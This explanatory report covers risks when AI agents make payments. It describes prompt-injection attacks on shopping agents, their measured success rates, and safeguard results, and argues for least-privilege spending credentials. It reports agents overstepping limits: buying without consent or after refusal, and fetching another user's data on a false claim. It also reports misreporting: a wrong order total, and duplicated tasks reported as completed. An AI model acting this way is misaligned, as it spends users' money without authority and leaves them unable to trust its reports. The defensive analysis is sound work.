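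The manipulation happened when the agent chose what to present, before the user approved the order, and it did not break the protocol's cryptography. The signed records prove only that nobody altered the order after approval. The user still has to approve the basket before paying, though. Debi and colleagues measured the ranking and did not test how many shoppers would have noticed the wrong shoes, so their 100% figure shows how often recommendations were manipulated, not how often shoppers lost money.

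In their other attack, a dishonest user talked to the agent directly. The system disclosed another user's data in two of ten trials and partially attempted to get such data in three others. In a typical failure, the agent accepted the attacker's claim to be someone else and fetched that person's record without checking again. The agent was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Ordinary software can prevent this failure by choosing the record according to who is logged in.

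Success rates based on only ten trials are imprecise. At 95% confidence, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%, and two out of ten with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%. The ranking result is still convincing evidence of a serious weakness in that system. The 20% figure shows that the attack can succeed, but it is a poor estimate of how often it does.

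### How to read an attack success rate

Published attack success rates differ mainly in what they count. A per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded. A per-scenario rate is the share of test situations in which at least one attempt succeeded, so it can rise but not fall as the attacker makes more attempts. Tests also differ in whether the attack changes. A static test replays a fixed collection of attacks, while an adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing what failed.

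Numbers in the Fable 5.1 card make the relation easy to check. They come from a benchmark that the AI security company Gray Swan built to test whether hidden instructions can make an agent do irreversible harm, including unintended financial transactions. The benchmark grew out of public attack competitions that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper written with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. Gray Swan kept 1,804 attacks that worked well across several models and used them in 37 scenarios.

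Fable 5.1 failed in 5 of 7,124 runs, so the per-attempt rate p is about 0.07%. The formula used earlier for pages in a long session also works for repeated attempts, if they are independent. For 15 attempts:

1 − (1 − 0.0007)¹⁵ ≈ 1.0%

Anthropic reports a 1.0% chance that an attack succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker who reaches a thousand similar agents once each has about a 50% chance of at least one success. This is only a rough guide to what a mass email could do, because every benchmark run shows the model a selected attack, while most real pages and emails contain none.

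Attack attempts are often far from independent. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, an attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts. If the attempts had been independent, with that success rate, the attacker would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios, but it broke 31 and failed every attempt on the other nine. A payment agent's average can therefore hide one kind of page or task where attacks succeed nearly every time, and an attacker who finds it has no reason to try the others.

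An agent that resists all of 300 independent attacks could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, it would resist all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 1% is the approximate 95% upper bound. When no attack succeeds, dividing three by the number of trials approximates this bound. The bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test and doesn't cover attackers who use new methods.

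### Results for current models

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed injection results, and in February 2026 VentureBeat named it as the only AI developer publishing such numbers. The table gives the September results for Fable 5.1 from tests that Anthropic ran or commissioned, other than the Gray Swan benchmark. "Computer use" means operating a desktop through its ordinary windows and buttons. The safeguards check what the agent reads before the model acts on it. In the browser test, they also filter the agent's actions.

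| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successes without injection safeguards | Successes with them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios | None; 0 of 110 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts; 36 of 40 |

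The browser row is the most relevant to an agent that fills in ordinary checkout pages. No attack succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.7% on the success rate. This bound counts scenarios rather than all 1,100 attempts, which would give 0.3%, because the ten attempts at each scenario are too similar to count as separate trials. Anthropic replayed attacks that human attackers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The result is therefore good evidence that the safeguards stop known attacks, but weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker who can study the current system.

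The coding rows are less relevant to shopping, but they include an attacker optimised on the test scenarios themselves. Anthropic calls this set-up deliberately permissive, since a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact configuration and risks detection with every attempt. That argument is fair for one company's private agent but weaker for a popular shopping agent, because an attacker can get an account and practise on it.

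Among models not made by Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best on the Gray Swan benchmark, with an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%, so the choice of model can change the risk considerably. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without injection-specific safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have had some, so Anthropic's lead does not come from such safeguards.

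These are not quite the latest models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, part of Google's newer Gemini 4 generation, and on leading models from every other provider in its test. Its scenarios are long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor sells AI security and advertises its benchmark as the only known one to succeed against Carbon, which also suggests that Carbon is hard to attack.

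### Will better models make the problem disappear?

There is a serious case that models will come to resist prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet" and said it was very hard to attack successfully (quoted in Willison, 2026).

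Models have become much better at resisting attacks over the year. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded 17.8% of the time in computer use. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Seven months later, an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 14 scenarios. The attackers in the two tests may not have been equally strong, but only a very large difference would explain that drop. Safeguards have improved as well. In an earlier browser test with an adaptive attacker, Anthropic found that the old safeguards cut the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 7.6%, while new ones cut it to 1.4%.

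Still, a low attack success rate applies only to the attacker tested, and attackers improve. The earlier coding attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 with extended reasoning and no injection safeguards. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Against the same setup, it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. With the safeguards on, it still succeeded in 18.21% of attempts and at least once in every scenario.

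Something similar happened on the public benchmark, on a smaller scale. In July, The Decoder reported Opus 5's rate at 15 attempts as 2.0%. In September, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. The test conditions also changed in other ways, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase. Even so, a card from July was out of date by September.

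The model that the user chose may also not be the one that reads the hostile page. When Fable 5.1's filters for cybersecurity or biology flag a request, an older model answers in its place. In the test with the earlier coding attacker, the older model, Opus 4.8, handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and every successful attack went through it. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests and resisted the attack in all of them. With the stronger attacker, it resisted all 2,826 that it answered. The newer model may well be as robust as those results suggest, but the customer gets the combined system, which, without safeguards, failed in more than half of the attempts.

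Such switches are rarer in the browser, where older models took over in 16% of attempts, but those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks without safeguards. More capable models also aren't always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 5 is less capable than Fable 5.1, but under the same conditions 0.28% of browser attacks succeeded against it, about a tenth of Fable 5.1's rate.

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, and David C of the National Cyber Security Centre reached much the same view from how language models work. The 2026 results don't settle that question, but they make it reasonable to expect that a well-protected agent will resist most attacks, though not to plan on it resisting all of them. Some of the attacks in this section would work even if the model never followed an injected instruction. A forged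 invoice contains a wrong account number rather than an instruction, and a malicious tool can change the recipient after the model has finished its work.

A buyer comparing agents needs more information than "99% resistant". The figure should come from tests that match how the agent will be used, such as in a browser, with the same safeguards and any substitute models that the product uses. It should be reported with the number of attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could adapt. Even then, a resistance rate doesn't measure how much money is at risk. An agent that fails once in a thousand attempts can lose $40 or a whole credit line, depending on the credential it holds.

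## How agents misspend with no attacker involved

An agent can also lose money on an honest website. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey A. Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an early agent with its own web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Fowler wrote that he logged it in to his grocery delivery services so that it could search them, which also let it use the credit cards he had saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order, so it moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his card app alerted him to a purchase.

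The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records that OpenAI's Operator bought eggs without the user's consent. The eggs cost $13.19, but a tip, a priority fee and charges for delivery, service and a bag brought the total to $31.43, which Operator reported as $19.68. OpenAI said that Operator should have asked for confirmation first, and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The safeguard apparently relied on the agent itself to request confirmation.

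### Seven kinds of error

In one purchase, Operator treated a request for prices as an order, paid with access it had received for searching, and got the total wrong. The table sorts such errors by where they arise and shows what the user would see on a card or bank statement.

| Error | Where it arises | Example | On the statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misread instruction | Reading the request | The user asks for prices and the agent buys | An unexpected charge, often from a shop she uses |
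| Wrong item or quantity | Choosing the product or filling the basket | Ink for another printer, or three cartridges | The expected $38 for the wrong ink; $114 for three |
| Wrong payee | Looking up whom to pay | A plumber with a similar name | A stranger's name, or the name the agent typed, which may look right |
| Stale price | Between reading the price and paying | $38 on the product page, $46 at checkout | The right shop, but more than the agent reported |
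| Duplicate order | Retrying after a timeout | The agent orders the same cartridge again | Two equal charges from one shop, often minutes apart |
| Unnoticed subscription | Checkout | A ticked box for monthly delivery | A normal first charge, then another a month later |
| Credential used for another task | Later in the session | The card given for ink pays for a hotel | A valid charge from a merchant that has nothing to do with ink |

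A statement lists the merchant, date and amount but not the items, so it won't show that an agent bought the wrong ink if the price was as expected. The user has to read the order confirmation or open the parcel to catch the error.

In tests, agents often buy too readily. In *ShopSimulator* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, shopped for a simulated customer, and nearly 80% of its errors at the "buy now" step were purchases made without confirming the details or after the customer had explicitly refused. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) found that sixteen models would commit to a purchase even when the product suited the user poorly or the model itself had flagged that it lacked sufficient grounds to buy. The same paper cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete the purchase alone. A request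 to "find" something is therefore weak evidence that the user wants to buy it.

Agents misread prices too. The browsing agents in *AgenticShop* (2026) sometimes took a product's price from an alternative displayed nearby. Operator told Fowler that an internet plan was $13 a month because it missed the minus sign in front of the figure, which meant $13 less than his current bill. A page can also leave the full price unclear. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) gives the example of a resort whose rate page doesn't mention tax, so an agent can't tell from the page whether the stay fits the budget.

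A user's permission can become outdated, just as a price can. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, realises during the negotiations that it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000. Checking both the price and the limit immediately before payment prevents this error.

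### One purchase, two charges

Suppose the agent buys the ink through a payment service's API and the connection fails at a bad moment:

1. The agent sends a request to charge $38.
2. The service charges the card and sends a confirmation.
3. The confirmation gets lost on the way, and the agent's software reports a timeout.
4. The agent assumes that the payment failed and sends the request again.
5. The service treats this as a new purchase and charges another $38.

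The agent can't tell from the timeout alone whether the charge went through, because it would see the same message if the request had never arrived. If it retries, the user may pay twice, and if it gives up, she may get no ink.

An idempotency key, a unique label for one intended purchase, solves this problem. The agent's software creates the key before the first attempt and attaches it to every attempt. At step 2, the service stores the key with the result. At step 5, it recognises the key, skips the charge and returns the original confirmation that the agent missed, so the user pays $38 only once. In Stripe's version, the service rejects a repeated key if other details, such as the amount, have changed.

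*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well agents cope with such faults in 25,930 runs on simulated services for billing, email, social media and other work. When a reply was lost, the six strongest models usually checked whether the action had gone through before trying again, and they duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. All the models had been instructed to do everything exactly once. Removing that instruction raised the duplicate rate, mostly among the weaker models.

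Checking before retrying fails when the original request is still pending. The agent finds no charge and sends a second request, and then the first one goes through. The strongest models duplicated the action this way in 56% of runs. Li proves that checking cannot solve the problem unless the delay has a known limit. Until the original request takes effect, the agent cannot tell whether it has failed or is still on its way. An agent that will eventually retry a failed request will therefore also retry a pending one if the delay is long enough. Waiting helps only partly. With simulated delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking and retrying still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

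Most actions in the simulation did not accept idempotency keys, but card charges did. When an action accepted a key, the strongest models nearly always attached one, and they duplicated the action in only 1.5% of the runs where a fault left its outcome unclear. In a separate experiment, Li made every action accept keys, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. When agents retried a slow request with its original key, none of the 432 retries produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or created a new key for the retry.

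It is safer for ordinary software to keep the key for retrying a task than to leave it to the model. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key for retrying a software task and a second key that offered no protection. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the second key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose the valid key every time.

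The software can compute the key from the purchase itself. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) combines the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a rounded time, so an agent that has forgotten its first order may still produce the same key. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) lists lost context among the reasons why agents repeat calls, and a summary of a long session could easily leave out that the ink is already on order. But because the time is rounded, a retry just after it rolls over gets a new key, and a user who wants a second cartridge a minute later may not get it because the key hasn't changed. A random key, stored with each purchase the user approves, avoids both problems as long as the software also records which purchases it has already made.

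Keys expire as well. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) notes that a draft internet standard for these keys lets the service decide how long to remember them. If a service remembers keys for 24 hours, an agent that stalls on Friday and retries on Monday can pay twice with the same key. To prevent this, the key's lifetime has to cover the longest possible gap between attempts.

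An agent using an ordinary checkout page normally can't attach its own key, so the shop's software has to recognise that a second click on "place order" repeats the first. Before clicking again, the agent should check the order history and the user's email, and ask the user if neither shows whether the order went through. Software that automatically repeats failed requests is worse here than a careless model, because it can duplicate the payment before the model sees an error. In Li's tests, adding such retries cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

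The user can't rely on the agent to tell her about a double charge, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate. Her statement may show two pending charges of $38. If the shop notices before it captures the second one, it can release the hold without a refund.

### How agents choose what to buy

An agent can also waste money on a purchase that looks normal by picking a worse or more expensive product than it needed to. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied the prices, ratings and labels, so any consistent effect of position had to come from the agent. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it chose the same product about five times as often near the middle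 of the top row. For that model and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price.

Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced its effect, which remained when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. When products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found a bias towards the first option, which was chosen in 56.3% of 14,976 trials.

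*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for listing order. In this Microsoft simulation, customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and accept an offer. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, wherever it appeared in the search results. But every model strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1 was among the least biased, and in one setting it still took the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13%.

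The two studies do not necessarily conflict, even though both tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the mock shop, the agent chose directly from the page. In the market, it had to contact businesses first, which may have shifted its bias from the order of listings to the order of replies. Either bias hurts the user in a similar way, because an agent that accepts the first tolerable offer isn't comparing prices. Returning a hundred search results instead of three also reduced the total benefit to customers, after subtracting what they paid, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

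Some shops use dark patterns, which are page designs that trick buyers into spending more, such as preselected premium shipping or an extra item slipped into the basket. These tricks target human shoppers and contain no instructions for an AI, so they are not prompt injection. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 600 generated tasks, such as buying a bouquet on a page that adds a vase. The tricks worked on agents in 60% to 79% of attempts, depending on the agent, and on humans in 31%. On the same pages without the tricks, agents completed nearly every task and never ended up with the unwanted result.

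The gap between agents and humans depends on the trick. Agents fell for hidden extras and pre-selected options in 50% to 86% of attempts, and humans did in 55%. When a page put obstacles in the way of the cheaper or simpler option, agents failed in at least 86% of attempts, compared with 44% for humans. The generated pages may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers had software make the tricks harder after an agent's first try. But agents also did worse than humans on saved copies of real websites, where the rates were 55% to 71% for agents and 33% for humans.

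Cuvin and colleagues also found that larger models were more susceptible, while *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) found larger models more faithful to the user in its tests. A bigger model is therefore not a dependable remedy. Most of the shopping results here come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. The kinds of error are more likely to persist than the rates. A buyer can test for these errors with little effort by giving an agent a practice shop with a pre-ticked box and a slightly cheaper product in the bottom row.

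### Reports from banks

There is less evidence from real accounts. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on October 22, 2026, that major US banks were detecting outside AI agents in customer accounts, and that some agents had attempted actions apparently without their users' instructions. She cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Customers had generally given the agents their logins, so the agents were "unauthorized" only in that the banks had not approved them. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

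Morgan Stanley, one of several banks that have begun restricting such agents, told Axios it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Mills also writes that many banks cannot tell whether an agent's activity is user-directed, so it is unclear how they would recognise an agent that had exceeded its instructions. A transfer that looks strange to the bank may be what the customer asked for. The Axios report is a reason to take the risk seriously with bank logins, but it can't show how common the problem is because it gives no number of cases or sum lost.

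### Limits on mistakes and attacks

A $40 cap or a basket check would block both an $88 order prompted by a malicious review and an order in which the agent overlooked an expensive extra. If the card expires after the purchase, neither a stranger nor an agent acting in error can use it to book a hotel that afternoon.

The egg purchase shows why the limits have to fit the task. A card restricted to Instacart and capped at $40 would still have allowed the $31.43 charge. Fowler had asked only for a search, so the agent needed no means of payment. If it had to use a logged-in account with a saved card, something other than the model should have blocked the order until he approved it.

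Other protections work against either mistakes or attacks, but not both. Filters for prompt injection don't prevent errors caused by a lost confirmation or a missed minus sign. An idempotency key prevents an accidental repeat, but an attacker who controls the agent can request a new purchase with a new key. Average error rates are more informative for mistakes than for attacks, because an attacker can study the agent, try again, and keep each payment just below the cap.

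Money spent by mistake is usually easier to recover than stolen money, because it tends to go to a legitimate merchant that has a reputation to protect and can cancel a duplicate order or take back the wrong item. But groceries and non-refundable hotel rooms may still be a loss, and a bank transfer to the wrong person can be difficult to reverse. With a crypto wallet, one wrong character in the address can cost as much as a theft if the result is still a valid address.

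## Working out the possible loss, and the argument for least privilege

The cost of an agent's failures depends on how much its credential lets it spend. According to *Security Principles*, a textbook chapter from Berkeley's computer security course CS 161, least privilege can lower the expected cost of failures, though it doesn't make them less likely. A user can estimate that cost before giving the agent a credential.

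### Sizing a credential

Maximum loss is the most money someone can lose through a credential before it expires, it reaches its limit or its owner cancels it. Expected loss is the average loss over a period such as a year, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results.

The Berkeley textbook's design principles support using both the maximum and the expected loss. Conservative design means judging a system by its worst plausible failure, which for a credential is the maximum loss. The textbook also says that security is economics and warns against putting "a $100 lock on a $1 item", a comparison that requires the expected loss. A user might first ask whether she could bear the maximum loss, then use the expected loss to decide how much trouble a tighter limit is worth.

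Six facts about a credential determine these figures. The table compares a pasted card that has $8,000 of available credit with a card issued only to buy the ink.

| Fact | What to find out | Pasted card | Card for the ink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount limit | The most that one charge, and all charges together, can take | $8,000 | $40 |
| Number of uses | How many charges the card allows | Any number | One |
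| Permitted payees | Who can receive the money | Any merchant that takes the card | The ink shop |
| Lifetime | When the card stops working | In several years | After the order, or tonight |
| Time to detection | How long a misuse goes unnoticed | Perhaps until the next statement | Matters little, because the card has already expired |
| Reversibility | How much of the money can come back | Depends on a refund or dispute | The same |

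The maximum loss is the smallest of three amounts: the money available, the limit per charge times the number of charges, and the limit per period times the number of periods before someone cancels the card. Restricting payees doesn't reduce the maximum, but it means fewer people can collect the money. Finally, if the user expects to recover half of any loss, she can halve her estimate of the loss.

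These limits may be looser than they sound. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls*, a guide to paying for web services with cryptocurrency, warns that a funded wallet "pays whatever the merchant quotes" unless a rule prevents it, so a low balance is no substitute for a spending limit. True Link Financial's *Spending Limits* tells its cardholders that a limit on each purchase doesn't restrict the number of purchases. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a guide for companies that issue cards through Stripe, describes limits by type of merchant and by country. Limits by individual merchant are still in private preview, so a card meant for the ink shop might work at every stationery shop.

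Charges can slightly exceed even a firm spending limit. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* explains that spending controls apply when the issuer authorises a charge but not when the merchant captures the money, and tips or fees can raise the amount in between. In an example from Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a merchant gets approval for $75 and collects $92. A careful estimate of the maximum loss adds a margin for such increases.

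### A worked example

Suppose an agent runs 480 sessions a year, about 40 a month, and an attacker hijacks it in 0.1% of them, independently of one another. These numbers, and the others in the example, are illustrative. The chance of at least one hijack during the year is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 38%

In the first case, the agent can use a standing card with $8,000 available, the first hijacker takes all of it, and the user then cancels the card. The expected loss is 38% of $8,000, or about $3,050.

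If the agent instead gets a separate $60 card for each session, a hijacker can take at most $60 per hijack. The average number of hijacks in a year is 480 × 0.001 = 0.48, so the expected annual loss is about $29. The agent is just as easy to hijack as before, so the chance of at least one hijack in a year remains 38%.

The maximum loss on each small card is $60, but across the year's 480 cards it is $28,800, which is more than the maximum loss on the standing card. There is practically no chance of losing that much if hijacks are independent, but they may not be. If the agent visits the same hostile page every day and nobody notices for a month, the attacker could take $60 from each of 40 sessions, or $2,400.

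The 0.1% is the least certain number in the example, so it is worth varying:

| Hijack rate per session | Chance of at least one in a year | Expected loss with the standing card | Expected loss with $60 cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 4.7% | $375 | $3 |
| 0.1% | 38% | $3,050 | $29 |
| 1% | 99% | $7,940 | $288 |

The standing card loses 130 times as much as the small cards at the lowest hijacking rate, but only 28 times as much at the highest, because a thief can empty it just once. The small cards would be worse if attackers hijacked more than about 28% of sessions, but an agent hijacked that often should not be given any card.

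Laboratory attack rates don't show which row of the table is right, because most real pages contain no attack, so *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how common injected instructions are on real pages. Google also scanned the public web for known injection patterns, a method that misses new ones. It found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, though neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Because the threat is changing this quickly, the choice of card should make sense in more than one row.

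Detection time made no difference above because the hijacker emptied the card at once. It matters when a limit renews. Stripe sets a default limit of $500 a day on new cards, and its daily limits reset at midnight UTC, so a thief who starts just before midnight can take $1,000 within minutes. If the theft continues for d days before anyone notices, the loss can reach $500 × (d + 1), up to the $8,000 available:

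| Days until someone notices | Maximum loss | Expected loss over the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1,000 | $381 |
| 7 | $4,000 | $1,525 |
| 15 or more | $8,000 | $3,050 |

If the user's bank pays off the card automatically each month, each payment restores the available credit, so the loss can exceed $8,000. Fast detection helps, but even a user who checks her account every day has an expected loss about 13 times as high as with the $60 cards.

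### When the agent can issue its own cards

The $60 card limit caps the total loss at $60 only if the agent gets one card per session. If the agent can create cards for itself, a hijacker can have it create 133 cards, each with a $60 limit, and spend $7,980. The expected loss then returns to about $3,050.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that to find out whether a user could read a file, one has to check whether he has access to it, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may make that change, and so on. For an agent's card, one similarly has to check who can raise the limit, unfreeze the card or create another one.

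Under the rules in *Agent cards*, from the business banking company Mercury, an agent can read the number of a card that a human has made for it, but it can't create such a card or change its limit. It can create ordinary virtual cards, but it can't read their numbers. Because an agent can't both read a card's number and set its limit, the most it can spend is the total of the limits that humans have set.

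If a company enables the right Stripe tools, its agent can create both cards and cardholders, the people or businesses in whose name Stripe issues cards. A spending limit on a cardholder covers all of that cardholder's cards, so it can limit the total even if the agent creates more cards. But an agent that can also create cardholders can get around the limit by issuing cards to a new one. At the default limit of $500 a day per card, 16 new cards would be enough to spend $8,000 in a day. Stripe's running totals can also lag by up to 30 seconds, which may let a quick series of charges exceed a limit.

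Meow, a financial technology company that lets agents issue cards, makes the case for doing so in *Corporate Cards for AI Agents* (2026). Agents often need to subscribe to software, buy small amounts of computing time or pay a new supplier, and Meow argues that the main question is how to limit the cards they issue. Its customers can turn off card issuing, and a daily cap applies to everything an agent spends. But the cap has to suit the user. Meow's example of $10,000 a day would not protect the owner of an $8,000 card. With a cap of $120 per session, the agent could still replace a card that failed, and the expected loss in the worked example would be about $58.

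Checkout.com's *Card controls* describes a suitable design for such a cap. If the company sets a card's lifetime limit at €100, a customer can lower it to €80 but can't raise it to €150. An agent with the same power could narrow its own credentials but not widen them.

### The argument in four premises

The general case for least privilege in payments runs as follows:

1. Nobody can rule out misuse of an agent's payment credential.
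2. The possible loss grows with the authority the credential gives.
3. Most tasks need little authority.
4. Narrowing the authority costs less than the loss it avoids.

If all four are true, least privilege follows.

The first premise is well supported, since models can still fall for prompt injection and agents misspend even without an attacker. In a post on designing agents, OpenAI recommends limiting the impact of manipulation "even if some attacks succeed". There may be exceptions, such as an agent that pays one fixed bill to an account number its user typed in, and reads nothing else. But the premise would hold even if the chance of failure were one in a billion, so it gives a reason to examine the cost of misuse without showing that the cost is high.

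On the second premise, maximum loss grows with authority almost by definition, but actual losses may grow more slowly. An issuer might block a hijacker's purchases after the first $1,000, which would reduce the standing card's expected loss to about $380. A narrow credential also protects little if the agent has a broader one. The Berkeley textbook compares this sort of mistake to fitting an expensive deadbolt to a screen door. If the browser is logged in to a shop with a saved card, a hijacker can use that card instead of the $60 one.

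Narrow authority may also make misuse less common. Saltzer and Schroeder expected it to make "unintentional, unwanted, or improper uses of privilege" less likely, in a passage quoted in *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2005). Fortune (2025) quotes a related warning from OpenAI that "wide latitude" in a user's instructions makes it easier for hostile text to influence an agent. The Berkeley textbook's account implies that a $60 limit doesn't make the model harder to fool. But most attackers can't collect money from a card that works at only one shop, so they have less reason to try.

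The third premise is easiest to accept for amounts. An agent buying ink needs $40, and a company's agent can work without holding any money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that a company can keep its funds in one place and give its software permission to spend them. The premise is harder to accept for payees, because an agent looking for the cheapest hotel hasn't yet chosen whom to pay. The user can either let the card work at any hotel or issue it after the agent has chosen one.

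Some purchase approvals are also hard to express as a card limit. In an example from PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), a company approves a renewal with a named supplier, and its agent finds a cheaper quote elsewhere. Buying from the cheaper seller would stay within the spending limit but go beyond what the company approved.

The fourth premise depends on numbers. Stripe's US list price for a virtual card is $0.10, according to Nevermined, a vendor of payment tools for agents, so 480 cards would cost a company $48. The user's time is likely to cost more. Suppose she spends half a minute setting each limit, and in 5% of sessions the limit blocks a purchase she wanted and takes ten minutes to fix. That adds up to eight hours a year, or $240 at $30 an hour. With the cards, the total is $288, compared with about $3,020 in expected losses avoided.

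At a hijack rate of 0.1%, then, the small cards save much more than they cost. They cost more than they save only when the rate falls below about one hijack in 13,000 sessions. A user whose agent is hijacked less often than that could reasonably keep the standing card, although she might still prefer a certain cost of $288 to a small chance of losing $8,000, as people do when they buy insurance. If software takes each limit from the user's own order, she avoids most of the four hours of setting limits, and the small cards become worthwhile at a lower hijack rate.

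### Objections

Generous card fraud protection gives a consumer much less financial reason to use the small cards. If refunds returned 90% of every loss, the small cards would save the user only about $302 a year, barely more than the $288 they cost her. But refunds only shift the loss to a shop or bank, and whether the user gets one when her own agent made the payment is a legal question for a later section. Mercury tells its business customers that they are responsible for how their agents use their cards, and crypto transfers have no issuer to refund them.

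**Spending limits can block legitimate purchases**, sometimes in ways a user wouldn't expect. True Link Financial warns that a $30 limit can block a $28 restaurant bill because the restaurant may request extra money in advance for a tip. Mao and colleagues note that overly strict spending policies interfere with an agent's legitimate work, and that protections such as scoped tokens and multiple signatures can be too slow for high-frequency financial operations. In ordinary shopping, setting the limit slightly above the expected price prevents many blocked purchases, and those that remain usually delay the user by a few minutes. But if a missed payment would cancel an insurance policy, a tight limit could cost more than the theft it prevents.

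Most published defences of broad or lasting access also rest on this objection. They are practical and come largely from vendors. Stripe's guide allows customers to remove spending controls for "trusted agents with broad mandates", but doesn't explain how an agent would earn that trust. Meow's examples of subscriptions and new suppliers are more persuasive. A card that stops working after one purchase is useless for a monthly subscription, and Saltzer and Schroeder recognised that suddenly withdrawing access can severely disrupt a user's work. Such cases justify a lasting credential, but not an unlimited one. A card restricted to one supplier, with a monthly cap slightly above the subscription price, fits the principle of least privilege because the task continues from month to month.

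**Repeated approvals train people to click yes.** A user who sees 480 approval screens a year probably won't read them all carefully. The Berkeley textbook similarly notes that users put off software updates when the reminder interrupts their work. To replace a limit, approvals would also have to bring the standing card's expected loss down to $29, which would require the user to catch more than 99% of hijacked payments. The objection therefore applies to relying on approvals, while a $60 limit works without asking the user anything. Approvals are more useful when they are rare, for example for a new payee or a payment above the usual amount. In a study that PYMNTS cites, 61% of firms similarly reserved real-time identity verification signals for high-value or high-risk payments.

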